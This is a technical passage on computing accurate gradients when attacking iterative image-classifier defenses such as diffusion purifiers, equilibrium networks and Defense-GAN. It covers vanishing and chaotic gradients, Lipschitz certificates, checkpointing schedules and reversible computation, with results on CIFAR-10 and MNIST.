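The rows use the same model, so the loss function alone accounts for 39 points of apparent robustness. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) reports a similar effect in networks with very low-precision weights. Rescaling the scores raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100% without changing any of the networks' decisions.

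Rescaling lowered robust accuracy by only two or three points for most of the other CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at this budget. They attribute this to rounding error as well, but the evidence is weaker because rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, which would change the attack's direction even in exact arithmetic. Their error bound treats rounding error as a fixed amount, which is reasonable for a probability minus 1, but a small number stored on its own keeps its relative precision until it underflows.

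Margin losses and rescaled scores fix only the gradient that enters the loop. To prevent underflow inside the loop, the attacker can divide the vector a(t) by its length after each backward step. The recursion a(t) = J(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) is linear, so this changes the size of the result but not its direction. If the loop re-injects the image, the program must also divide the running total by the same factor, or contributions from different steps will have the wrong relative sizes.

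Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass is simpler but less effective. Half precision cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so if each step shrinks the gradient by a factor of 0.8, this adds at most about 50 steps before the gradient rounds to zero. Switching to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers adds more steps but uses more memory and runs slower.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the part of the gradient that can change the label shrinks faster than the rest. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Their average is the starting state of the two-basin loop and decides the label. Their difference is the starting state of a second loop, which multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step and has no effect on the label. Let the loss be the second loop's final state minus the first loop's final state.

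If both pixels are 0.05, after 200 steps the gradient through the second loop is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than half a million times larger than the gradient through the first, so it determines the sign of both components of the total gradient. PGD raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, so their average stays at 0.05 and the label never flips. Lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.05 would have flipped it. Rescaling the whole gradient can't correct the signs, because it preserves the ratio between the two loops' gradients.

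Athalye and colleagues suggest a way to avoid differentiating such a loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, then searches over the inputs to h. Because the loop has no effect on these images, the attacker doesn't need its derivatives. This method can only find adversarial examples that are fixed points of the loop, and there may be none within the attack budget.

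### What contraction can prove

Contraction can also provide real evidence of robustness. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to turn such a constant into a guarantee. Let the margin be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. If K holds for the map from image to scores, with both measured in Euclidean length, then no perturbation shorter than

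margin / (√2 · K)

can change the label. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) includes a proof that no larger guarantee is possible if K and the margin are all one knows.

The guarantee, or certificate, doesn't rely on an attack, so bad gradients can't inflate it. A lower bound on robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate is at least as large as the perturbation budget. An attack gives an upper bound.

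The formula also shows why a small gradient alone is little evidence of robustness. Dividing all the scores by a million divides every gradient and the margin by a million too, so the certificate doesn't change. K also has to be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere between images, which may be far from the image under test. In the two-basin loop with T = 200, the slope is steepest at the cliff at zero, so K is 190 million. When the sign of a single score gives the label, the certified distance is the score divided by K. The score here is 1, so the certified distance is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the true distance to the cliff is 0.05.

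A loop that contracts and re-injects the image can do much better. With q = 0.8 and b = 1, the loop's Lipschitz constant is at most 5. If the final layer doesn't increase it, a margin of 1 certifies a Euclidean distance of 0.14. For a CIFAR-10 image, this covers a change of about 0.65/255 in every pixel, which is far below the usual budget of 8/255.

The strongest results for loops concern monotone equilibrium networks, whose weights satisfy a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, study networks whose equilibrium z for an input x satisfies z = σ(Wz + Ux + c), where W, U and c are trained weights and σ is an activation function with slope between 0 and 1. They prove that the equilibrium exists and is unique if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ positive definite. A stricter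 version of the condition caps the network's Lipschitz constant at a value chosen before training. They construct the weights so that the condition always holds, so ordinary training methods work without extra constraints.

These bounds can be close to the true values. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, for such networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the proved Lipschitz constants were only slightly larger than the greatest sensitivities found by searching for adversarial perturbations. Limiting the constant also reduced the error on clean images, compared with a network that was only guaranteed to have an equilibrium.

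However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and these constants measure changes by Euclidean length, whereas most attacks limit the change to each pixel. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) found that an earlier method gave rather crude bounds for per-pixel changes, and computed tighter ones. Yang and colleagues note that certification methods for monotone networks scale poorly and that the restriction on the weights limits their use. Ordinary equilibrium models have no such guarantee. Changing the image moves their fixed points, even though those points may attract nearby states, and earlier experiments had already shown these models to be vulnerable.

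Repeating a certified network's update doesn't always contract. For a single unit, the condition of Revay and colleagues requires only that W be below 1, so the network z = max(0, −3z + x) satisfies it. At x = 4 its equilibrium is 1, and a small change in x moves the equilibrium by a quarter as much. Yet repeating the update from 0 gives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Moving only a quarter of the way at each step reaches 1 in one step. An attacker who unrolls the wrong iteration can therefore get a useless gradient from a network that is provably insensitive to small changes. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026), which studies how to compute equilibria within a guaranteed amount of computation, includes a direct formula for units like this one that doesn't require contraction.

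A contracting update doesn't by itself give a certificate. Sato and Iiduka redesigned an image-classifying equilibrium model so that its settings determine an upper limit on the contraction factor. On CIFAR-10, the original model had 93.23% accuracy on clean images. The redesigned model had 91.44% with a limit of 1.0, just short of guaranteed convergence, and 90.47% with a limit of 0.03, where it needed only two iterations per image.

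Their limit fixes q, the term in the re-injection bound for how strongly one state affects the next, but leaves out b, the term for how strongly the image enters. One of their example settings gives q = 0.86, which allows a sensitivity of up to about 7b, while q = 0.03 allows up to about 1.03b. A certificate based on either figure would also require a bound on b, the final layer's Lipschitz constant, and the margin for each image.

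## Exploding gradients and chaotic loops

Some loops push nearby states apart. Their gradients grow with the number of iterations, which can hurt an attack as much as shrinking gradients can. The loss may rise and fall many times within a single attack step, so its slope at the starting image does not predict the loss at the end of the step.

### How fast the gradient grows

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the product of the step Jacobians grows:

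λ = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · ln ‖J(T−1) ⋯ J(0)‖

Here the bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. For large T, the product's size is roughly e^(λT). A loop with contraction factor q has λ of at most ln q, which is negative. If λ is positive, a tiny difference between two starting images grows exponentially until it is about as large as the range of the states. In chaotic loops, differences grow this way while the states stay bounded.

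The eigenvalues of individual steps can be misleading about growth over several steps. Suppose one step takes (a, b) to (0, 2a) and the next takes (a, b) to (2b, 0). Each step's matrix has only zero eigenvalues, but together the steps turn (a, b) into (4a, 0). An attacker therefore has to measure the growth of the product of all the steps' matrices.

Re-injecting the image doesn't help here, because the earliest influence passes through the most Jacobians and swamps the rest.

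### A chaotic loop with one pixel

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos:

z(t+1) = 4 · z(t) · (1 − z(t))

Let the starting state be a one-pixel image with a value x between 0 and 1. The state then stays between 0 and 1. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 for almost every starting value, so the gradient doubles at each step on average.

At x = 0.3 the gradient is negative for each loop length below, so an attacker who wants to raise the final state lowers the pixel. The table compares the predicted and actual effects of lowering it by 2/255, a typical attack step:

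| Steps T | Exact gradient at 0.3 | Predicted change in final state | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −19.8 | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| 10 | −455 | +3.6 | +0.12 |
| 20 | −540,000 | +4,200 | −0.02 |

The gradients are correct, and a small enough change to x would confirm them. But after T steps, the final state plotted against x has 2^(T−1) peaks of height 1. Near x = 0.3, the peaks are about 0.003 apart when T = 10 and 0.000003 apart when T = 20, so the attack step crosses almost 3 peaks in the first case and about 2,900 in the second.

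Such a gradient can also obscure a direction that raises the loss. Suppose the loss is z(20) + 50x, where the second term represents a path from the pixel to the loss that bypasses the loop. Raising x by the full budget of 8/255 adds about 1.6 to the second term and can lower the first by at most 1, so the loss must rise. But the total gradient is still about −540,000, so PGD lowers the pixel. With 3,072 such pixels, the gradient signs would be nearly random. The pixels moving one way would typically outnumber the others by about 55, so a step would gain or lose less than 2% of what the right signs would achieve.

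The map also roughly doubles any rounding error at each step. Because 32-bit numbers hold 24 binary digits, the computed state bears no relation to the exact one after roughly 24 steps. The gradient overflows half precision after about 16 steps and 32-bit numbers after about 128. Dividing the backward vector by its length prevents both overflow and underflow but does not change its direction.

### Measurements in simulators

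*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports the same behavior in physics simulations and in optimizers that are themselves neural networks. The paper differentiates with respect to parameters, while an attacker would differentiate with respect to pixels, but both gradients contain the same product of Jacobians.

In one experiment, a neural network controlled a simulated robot called Ant. With all randomness fixed, the loss along one direction in the network's weights was smooth for short simulations and jagged for long ones. Averaging over random runs made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the length of the simulation. Averaging N gradients reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed to estimate the gradient accurately also grows exponentially.

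The growth depended on the network's weights. At the original random weights, many eigenvalues of the step Jacobian were larger than 1 and the gradient exploded. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, includes a case with no growth, in which a simulated chain bounces off a single wall and moves away. A long loop therefore doesn't always make gradients explode. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) traces the explosion to the Jacobians of chaotic systems and rules out computational inaccuracy as the cause, so more accurate arithmetic won't fix it.

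None of these systems is an image classifier, so the experiments don't indicate how many defenses are chaotic.

### Optimizers that converge before their derivatives do

A loop can settle down and still have a poor derivative for many steps. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, analyzed this for gradient descent on quadratic objectives. The case of a single number shows the cause. Let the loop minimize

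E(z, x) = ½ · c(x) · z² − b(x) · z

where the curvature c may depend on the image. With step size η and a fixed starting state, the distance to the minimum z⋆ is

z(t) − z⋆ = (1 − ηc)^t · (z(0) − z⋆)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives the error of the derivative:

dz(t)/dx − dz⋆/dx = −(1 − ηc)^t · dz⋆/dx − t · η · (dc/dx) · (1 − ηc)^(t−1) · (z(0) − z⋆)

The last term contains a factor of t, so it can grow before the power of (1 − ηc) shrinks it. If the curvature doesn't depend on the image, this term is zero and the derivative converges as fast as the state. This was the case for the earlier loop that moved the state a tenth of the way toward x at each step.

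With many dimensions, let the curvature range from c_min to c_max, and let κ be c_min/c_max. Scieur and colleagues derive upper bounds on the derivative's error for two step sizes, here as multiples of the initial error:

| Step size | Bound after t steps |
|---|---|
| 1/c_max | (1 − κ)^(t−1) · (1 + κ(t−1)) |
| 2/(c_max + c_min) | ((1 − κ)/(1 + κ))^(t−1) · (2t − 1) |

The larger step size brings the state to the minimum fastest in the worst case. But for κ = 0.01, its bound on the derivative's error rises to 37 times the initial error after about 50 iterations and takes about 325 iterations to fall back below the initial error. The bound for the smaller step size never rises, and it stays below the larger step size's bound until about iteration 515. Gradient descent converges for step sizes up to 2/c_max, but the bound is guaranteed to fall from the start only for step sizes below √2/c_max.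 Scieur and colleagues call this trade-off the curse of unrolling, and their experiments on regression problems show the same rise and fall.

These formulas assume that the objective's gradient at the starting state doesn't depend on the image. Defenses that re-inject the image usually violate this assumption, which adds another term with a factor of t to the bound. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) extends the analysis to smooth contracting loops in general. Its bound contains a term proportional to t · q^(t−1) times the starting state's distance from the fixed point. Starting closer to the fixed point therefore reduces the problem, as does leaving the early steps out of the backward pass. This is an upper bound, so the error may not rise in every such loop.

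These errors are measured against the derivative of the fully converged state. If a defense stops after 50 steps, the full gradient through those 50 steps is correct for that defense, however far it is from the converged derivative. The curse affects an attacker who replaces a long loop with a shorter copy, or who assumes convergence when the loop stops early.

The attacker can't change the defense, so a smaller inner step size also has to go in the attacker's copy of it. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps needed to get equally far, along with the compute and the number of stored states. If the objective has several minima, the copy may also end up at a different one than the defense does.

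Smaller steps prevent expansion only when it comes from overshooting. Where the objective has negative curvature −μ, each step of size η multiplies differences by 1 + ημ. Over T steps with a fixed total s = ηT, differences grow by a factor of (1 + ημ)^(s/η), which rises toward e^(μs) as η shrinks.

### Clipping and smoothing

Gradient clipping limits the size of a gradient and is common in training. Metz and colleagues tried many clipping strengths and learning rates on Ant, and none worked. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so clipping the final gradient has no effect, whether it shrinks the whole vector or caps each entry. Clipping at every backward step does affect the attack if the loop re-injects the image, because it biases the gradient toward the last steps of the loop.

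Clipping is more useful when an attacker averages several gradients. *∇Mimic* (2026), on training controllers for humanoid robots, describes a batch of 131,072 samples in which one gradient was 2.2 billion times as large as the median. Clipping the batch's combined gradient would have shrunk every other sample's contribution to almost nothing. Clipping each sample's gradient separately avoids this but makes the average a biased estimate.

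Smoothing replaces the loss at an image with its average over nearby images. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, estimate the gradient of this average as

(1/m) · Σ ∇L(x + σn(i)), summed over i = 1, …, m

where each n(i) is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. Each attack step then takes m gradients instead of one. This noise is the attacker's own, so the method also works on deterministic defenses, unlike averaging over a defense's own randomness.

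They tested it on two deterministic CIFAR-10 defenses with rugged losses. k-WTA uses a discontinuous activation function, and Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the classifier:

| Defense | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |

The smoothed attack uses more compute per step, which may explain part of the gain. But 10 smoothed steps did much better than 100 ordinary ones against k-WTA, though only about as well against Anti-Adversaries.

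Averaging gradients is impractical in a strongly chaotic loop. In the example with the loss z(20) + 50x, the slopes have a typical size of 800,000, so reducing the error of the average to 50, the size of the useful slope, would take about 260 million samples. Comparing loss values finds the right direction with only two evaluations, because between x − 8/255 and x + 8/255 the useful term rises by 3.1 and the chaotic term changes by at most 1. Metz and colleagues recommend estimates based on loss values for such systems, but the number of evaluations tends to grow with the number of pixels.

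### Defense-GAN and the change of variables

Defense-GAN is the best-known test of the change of variables, which searches among images that the loop leaves unchanged. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generator network G that turns a short vector z into an image. To classify an image x, the defense takes 200 gradient descent steps on ‖G(z) − x‖² from each of ten random starting vectors. The classifier then receives the reconstruction closest to x.

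Samangouei and colleagues argued that the loop makes the defense resilient because an attacker has to unroll it. Under a one-step gradient attack on MNIST, one classifier kept 94.7% accuracy with 25 descent steps and 98.8% with 200. They took this as evidence that longer loops are more robust.

Their other results suggest that the gradient was failing. When they computed the one-step attack on a separate substitute network, with the same limit on each pixel, the same classifier's accuracy fell to between 91% and 93%, so an attacker with less information did better. A stronger attack through the loop, with no limit on perturbation size, still left accuracy between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST, even though unlimited changes should defeat any classifier. Athalye and colleagues inferred that unrolling breaks the gradients, but these tests can't show whether the gradients explode or vanish.

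They replaced the search over images with a search over vectors v, minimizing

‖G(v) − x‖² + k · loss(G(v))

where this loss is low when the classifier is wrong and k sets its weight. A perfect projection would return G(v) unchanged, so the gradient has to pass through the generator only once. The search found an adversarial example for every image. The average Euclidean distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Part of that distance is the gap between the original image and the nearest one that the generator can produce.

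These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN. Its descent starts from random vectors and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it returns only an approximation of G(v). An attack that minimizes distance tends to stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA, which gave the 45% success rate mentioned earlier, with distances of up to 4.0.

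*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) returned to the search over v and allowed for the imperfect projection. The attack maximized a margin loss averaged over 100 random shifts of G(v), so that the image would still fool the classifier if the projection landed near G(v). With 20,000 descent steps per projection, accuracy fell to 3% at the same limit of 4.0. With the original 200 steps, the reconstructions varied more between runs, and trying six shift lengths for each image reduced accuracy to 5%.

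The limit of 4.0 is almost three times the average distance needed to fool the undefended classifier. Defense-GAN fails at that limit, but an attacker may still need larger changes to fool it than to fool the classifier alone.

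## Exact gradients within limited memory

When computing the full gradient doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory, an attacker can recompute parts of the loop during the backward pass. This takes longer, but the gradient stays exact as long as the recomputed steps match the ones the defense ran.

### Why memory grows with the number of steps

Ordinary backpropagation works from the last step to the first, so it has to keep values from each step until it reaches that step. The memory required depends on which values it keeps.

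*Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between a loop's hidden state and its internal state. The hidden state, here z(t), is what one step passes to the next. The internal state is everything needed to differentiate a step, including the activations (the outputs of the layers inside F), and is usually much larger.

For a CIFAR-10 purifier, z(t) is an image of 3,072 values. At four bytes per value, it takes about 12 KB, so all the states of a 1,500-step loop fit in 18 MB. The activations take far more memory. Du and colleagues ran their Langevin purifier on one image with a 16 GB graphics card. Ordinary backpropagation needed memory in proportion to the number of steps, and beyond 150 steps it no longer fit on the card. If 150 steps of a single random run roughly fill the card, each step takes about 107 MB, and 1,500 steps would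 take 160 GB.

### Storing states and recomputing the rest

Checkpointing stores some of the states, discards the activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. The simplest version stores every state:

1. Run the loop forward with gradient recording off. Save each state z(t) and any random numbers that step t uses.
2. Run the classifier on z(T) with recording on, and compute a(T), the gradient of the loss with respect to z(T).
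3. For t = T−1 down to 0, load z(t) and recompute z(t+1) with recording on, using the same random numbers. Backpropagate a(t+1) through this one step to get a(t). If the step uses the image directly, add B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) to a running total. Then discard the step's activations.
4. Return S(0)ᵀ · a(0) plus the running total.

The program holds at most one step's activations at a time. For the 1,500-step purifier, this reduces memory from 160 GB to about 125 MB. According to Gruslys and colleagues' count, the loop takes 2T − 1 forward steps instead of T, because every step except the last runs twice.

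### How many states to store

If even the states take too much memory, the program can store only some of them and rerun the loop from the nearest one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, divide a network of n layers into k equal segments and store only the output of each segment. On the way back, they rerun one segment at a time and keep all its activations until they have differentiated it. If every layer's output takes one unit of memory, the total is about

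n/k + k

which is smallest at k = √n, where it equals 2√n. The cost is one extra forward pass. With their method, the memory for a 1,000-layer image classifier fell from 48 GB to 7 GB.

Square-root spacing is a poor choice for the purifier, because one step's activations are thousands of times larger than a state. With k stored states, total memory is roughly 107 MB × 1,500/k + 12 KB × k, which keeps falling until k reaches 1,500. Storing every state therefore takes less memory than storing every 39th, for about the same amount of computation.

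Sparser schedules are more useful when the state is large, as in Predify, where it includes the activity of many layers. Chen and colleagues also apply their method recursively. In the version that uses the least memory, the program runs to the middle of the loop, saves that state and differentiates the second half, then returns to the start and differentiates the first half. Each half is split in the same way, so the number of stored states and the number of times each step runs both grow with the logarithm of T. *Divide-and-Conquer Checkpointing for Arbitrary Programs with No User Annotation* (Siskind and Pearlmutter, 2017) shows how to automate such schedules for any program.

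The midpoint isn't the best place to split. Let C(t, m) be the smallest number of forward steps needed to differentiate t steps with room for m states. Gruslys and colleagues compute it from

C(t, m) = min over y of [ y + C(t−y, m−1) + C(y, m) ]

The program runs y steps and saves the resulting state in one of its m memory slots. It differentiates the steps after that state using the other m − 1 slots, then frees the slot and differentiates the first y steps using all m.

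*New Algorithms for Optimal Online Checkpointing* gives a formula for the number of steps such schedules can cover. With c stored states, and each step run at most r times during the gradient calculation, a program can cover (c+r)!/(c! · r!) steps. Twelve states and r = 4 are enough for 1,820 steps. Zhang and Constantinescu (2021) credit Griewank and Walther with the first optimal schedule of this kind, implemented in software called Revolve. The schedule requires the number of steps in advance. If a defense stops when its state has converged, an attacker can run the defense once to count the steps, then plan the schedule.

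For 1,500 steps on one CIFAR-10 image, with the estimate of 107 MB per step, the costs are:

| Schedule | Stored at once | Memory | Forward steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Activations of 1,500 steps | 160 GB | 1,500 |
| Every state | 1,500 states, activations of 1 step | 125 MB | 2,999 |
| Square-root spacing | 39 states, activations of 39 steps | 4.2 GB | about 3,000 |
| Repeated halving | 12 states, activations of 1 step | 107 MB | about 9,200 |
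| Optimal splits | 12 states, activations of 1 step | 107 MB | about 6,900 |
| Starting state only | 1 state, activations of 1 step | 107 MB | 1,125,750 |

The last three rows save only 18 MB compared with storing every state, so they aren't worth the extra computation for this purifier.

### Full-gradient attacks on purifiers

Du and colleagues use the every-state schedule in their attack framework, MEFA. They keep the states and the random noise in main memory and load them onto the graphics card one step at a time. Memory use on the card stayed constant as the number of steps grew, including at 1,000 and 1,500 steps, where ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory. Main memory use still grows with T, but slowly, with 1,500 states and their noise taking about 37 MB per random run.

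The attack took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation over the same number of steps, which is more than the extra forward pass should add. Gruslys and colleagues estimate that a backward step takes about twice as long as a forward step, so adding a forward step should increase the total time by a third. An attacker doesn't need gradients for the network's weights, which makes the backward step faster and the relative increase closer to a half. Copying data between the two memories may explain some of the remaining difference.

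Computing time is now the main constraint. With 100 attack steps and 20 random runs per gradient, attacking the 1,500-step purifier takes 3 million Langevin steps per image, plus another 3 million for recomputation. On GPUs with 12 GB of memory, an experiment took 4.5 days for this purifier and 9 days for DiffPure, so Du and colleagues tested only 510 CIFAR-10 images.

Their main results at a budget of 8/255, scored over 50 purifications of each image, were:

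| Defense | Loop steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 93.33% | 42.75% |
| Discrete-time diffusion purifier | 100 | 92.94% | 35.29% |
| Langevin purifier, retrained with smooth activations | 1,500 | 85.69% | 6.08% |

With 510 images, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the diffusion purifiers and 2 points for the Langevin purifier. These margins are small enough to show that the Langevin purifier is much weaker. The 6.08% applies only to the retrained network.

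They also attacked DiffPure on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% Nie and colleagues had reported. These tests used 100 images, so the margins of error are 8 to 9 points, and the drop for the second classifier is less certain.

### When the recomputed steps don't match

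Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the program repeats each step exactly. Kassis and colleagues examined the code of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers and found several ways it failed to do this.

**Mismatched times.** A diffusion network takes the current time as an input. The widely used solver library torchsde converts the starting time to its own number format, then repeatedly subtracts the step length. Checkpointing code that does the same subtraction with ordinary Python numbers rounds differently, so the network receives slightly different times in the two passes.

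Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. The difference between the wrong and correct gradients was more than 90% of the correct gradient's length with 30 steps, and 100% with DiffPure's usual 100 steps. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the wrong gradient is nearly orthogonal to the correct one, because two gradients of equal length that differ by 100% of that length are only 60 degrees apart. An attack using the wrong gradient could still make progress at that angle.

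The error is also surprisingly large, because 100 roundings should shift the time by only a few millionths. Kassis and colleagues attribute it to accumulation over the steps. Some other part of the code may also have magnified it, for example by truncating the time to an integer index, where a tiny difference can change the result by one.

**Mismatched step lengths.** The published code of DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers, stored states from a forward run with short time steps, but its backward pass used steps twice as long. The recomputed steps therefore didn't lead from one stored state to the next. On one image, the resulting gradient differed by about 100% from the gradient of a loop that used the longer steps in both directions.

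If the program draws new noise when it recomputes a step, it gets a different state. In a plain diffusion purifier, this has little effect as long as the program stores every state, because added noise doesn't change the step's Jacobian. If it stores fewer states, new noise early in a segment between stored states changes all the later states in that segment, and so changes their Jacobians. Some guided purifiers also use random numbers inside the guidance, where they affect the Jacobian directly. Kassis and colleagues avoid the problem by recording the noise and reusing it.

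The software library PyTorch has a built-in checkpointing routine, *torch.utils.checkpoint*, that restores the random-number generator's state by default. Its documentation lists exceptions that can produce incorrect gradients. For example, the routine restores the state for only the main processor and one other type of device, and it can't guarantee matching results if the checkpointed function moves data to a new device partway through.

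**Nondeterministic kernels.** Graphics cards have several routines, called kernels, for the same convolution, and they round differently. The software may choose one kernel on the forward pass and another during recomputation. For DiffPure, this changed the gradient by about 0.007%. With deterministic kernels, the difference was exactly zero. An error this small can reverse the sign of a gradient entry only if the entry is close to zero, so it is unlikely to explain a failed attack by itself.

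The program can catch all four faults by checking that each recomputed state exactly matches the stored one. If it stores only some states, it can check those. This test can't detect missing derivatives, such as the guidance terms discussed earlier, because switching off a derivative doesn't change the states. Du and colleagues instead compared their checkpointed gradients with ordinary backpropagation where memory allowed, and found agreement to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. This comparison catches errors in the checkpointing code, but not a derivative that both methods omit.

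Kassis and colleagues then used their corrected code to attack DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They purified each finished adversarial image once and measured 48.05% robust accuracy. In 2024, Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% under the same kind of test. They also used checkpointing to backpropagate through every step.

The 14-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but the faults may not explain all of it, because the two attacks also differed in other ways, including the test images. Kassis and colleagues averaged each gradient over 128 random runs, far more than the 10 to 20 typical of earlier attacks, but used only ten attack steps. They also repeated a stricter test from Liu's group, which purifies each adversarial image 20 times and counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. With only ten runs per gradient, robust accuracy fell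 from the reported 56.25% to 30.86%, so the improvement doesn't depend on averaging over 128 runs.

Du and colleagues' result supports the lower figure. Their separately written code, also with one purification per image, produced the 45.69% mentioned earlier, which is within sampling error of 48.05%. However, two earlier attacks with approximate gradients had already reached 46.88% and 48.28% under similar tests. So an exact gradient is not always necessary to get a figure this low, and an attack described as exact can do worse than a good approximation if its code has errors.

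### Running the loop backwards

Reversible computation avoids storing states by reconstructing each one from the next. This requires an update that a program can invert. The best-known example is the reversible residual network, or RevNet, which Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each block splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

Here F and G are ordinary small networks that don't need to be invertible. The backward pass recovers the inputs by subtraction:

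x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

*Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (MacKay, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) reports that backpropagation through a reversible network takes 33% more arithmetic than ordinary backpropagation, or about 50% more time in practice. A RevNet still has to store the values before each pooling layer, because pooling discards information.

An attacker can use this method only if the defense already has an invertible update, because changing the update would change the defense. Many updates aren't invertible. For example, one that ends by setting negative values to zero can map different states to the same state.

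A contracting loop can't use RevNet's formula either, because a contracting step shrinks volumes in the space of states, while a RevNet block preserves them. Each of the block's two steps adds a function of one half of the state to the other half, which is a shear and so leaves volumes unchanged.

MacKay and colleagues found the same conflict in recurrent networks, which usually forget old information by multiplying their state by numbers below 1. They built versions that never forget and can therefore run backwards exactly. These versions failed at the trivial task of repeating each input symbol one step later, because a reversible network's final state has to contain the entire input sequence, which eventually exceeds the state's capacity.

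### Rounding errors in reverse

Some contracting updates are invertible on paper but not on a computer. Take the scalar loop from earlier:

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.1 x

The update z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + 0.1x has the inverse z(t) = (z(t+1) − 0.1x)/0.9. Each backward step divides any error in the state by 0.9, so over 200 steps the error grows by a factor of (1/0.9)²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 billion.

With x = 1 and a start at 0, the state after 200 steps should be less than 10⁻⁹ from 1. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is too coarse to represent that difference. If the final state is off by one such gap, the starting state reconstructed from it is off by about 85. In general, if every step of a loop shrinks all differences by a factor of q, going back k steps multiplies errors by about q^(−k).

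Counting bits gives the same limit. MacKay and colleagues show that multiplying a number by q loses log₂(1/q) bits, or about 0.15 bits per step when q is 0.9. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, so a loop that settles at a nonzero value loses all the information about its start after about 158 steps. With a 64-bit number, which has 53 significant bits, this takes about 349 steps, far fewer than the 1,500 steps in a Langevin purifier.

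The wrong states wouldn't affect the gradient in this linear loop, because the step Jacobian is 0.9 everywhere. In a nonlinear loop, the Jacobian depends on the state, and the reconstructed states may lie far outside the range the defense visits.

If the loop re-injects the image, the early steps that the program can't reconstruct contribute very little to the gradient, so the attacker can stop the backward pass when it reaches them. If the image only sets the starting state, reconstruction failure matters more because the whole gradient has to pass through those steps.

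MacKay and colleagues store the lost bits and restore them during the backward pass. This cut activation memory by a factor of 10 to 15 in recurrent networks without attention, a mechanism that gives a network access to its earlier states. For a loop with q = 0.9 and 1,500 steps, the lost bits take about 29 bytes per value, compared with 6,000 bytes for storing every state. But the method needs special arithmetic in the forward pass, so the attacker's copy of the defense would differ slightly from the original. For a CIFAR-10 purifier, it would save at most 18 MB.

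McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, make reversal work for equilibrium models by keeping the loop short. Their solver carries two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

y(n+1) = (1 − β) · y(n) + β · f(z(n), x)

z(n+1) = (1 − β) · z(n) + β · f(y(n+1), x)

Here f is the network and β sets how far each update moves. If f is contractive and β is not too large, both copies converge to the fixed point of f. To recover the previous state, the program subtracts the f term and divides by 1 − β, first for z and then for y. It can then backpropagate exactly through the solver's steps, whether or not the solver converged.

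The division magnifies rounding errors roughly twofold per step at β = 0.5 and tenfold at β = 0.9, the two ends of the range that worked well. McCallum and colleagues therefore do the additions and subtractions in 64-bit arithmetic, but its 53 significant bits would still run out after about 53 steps at β = 0.5 and 16 at β = 0.9. Their models need far fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, one reached 94.4% clean accuracy with an average of eight evaluations of f at each image scale. An attacker could use the same reverse pass to get an exact gradient for such a model, but not for an existing equilibrium model that uses a different solver.

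## Gradients from the fixed point

If a loop settles at a fixed point, an attacker can compute the gradient from the equation that the point satisfies, without storing or recomputing the steps that led there.

### Differentiating the equilibrium equation

Suppose the loop has settled at a state z⋆ with

z⋆ = F(z⋆, x)

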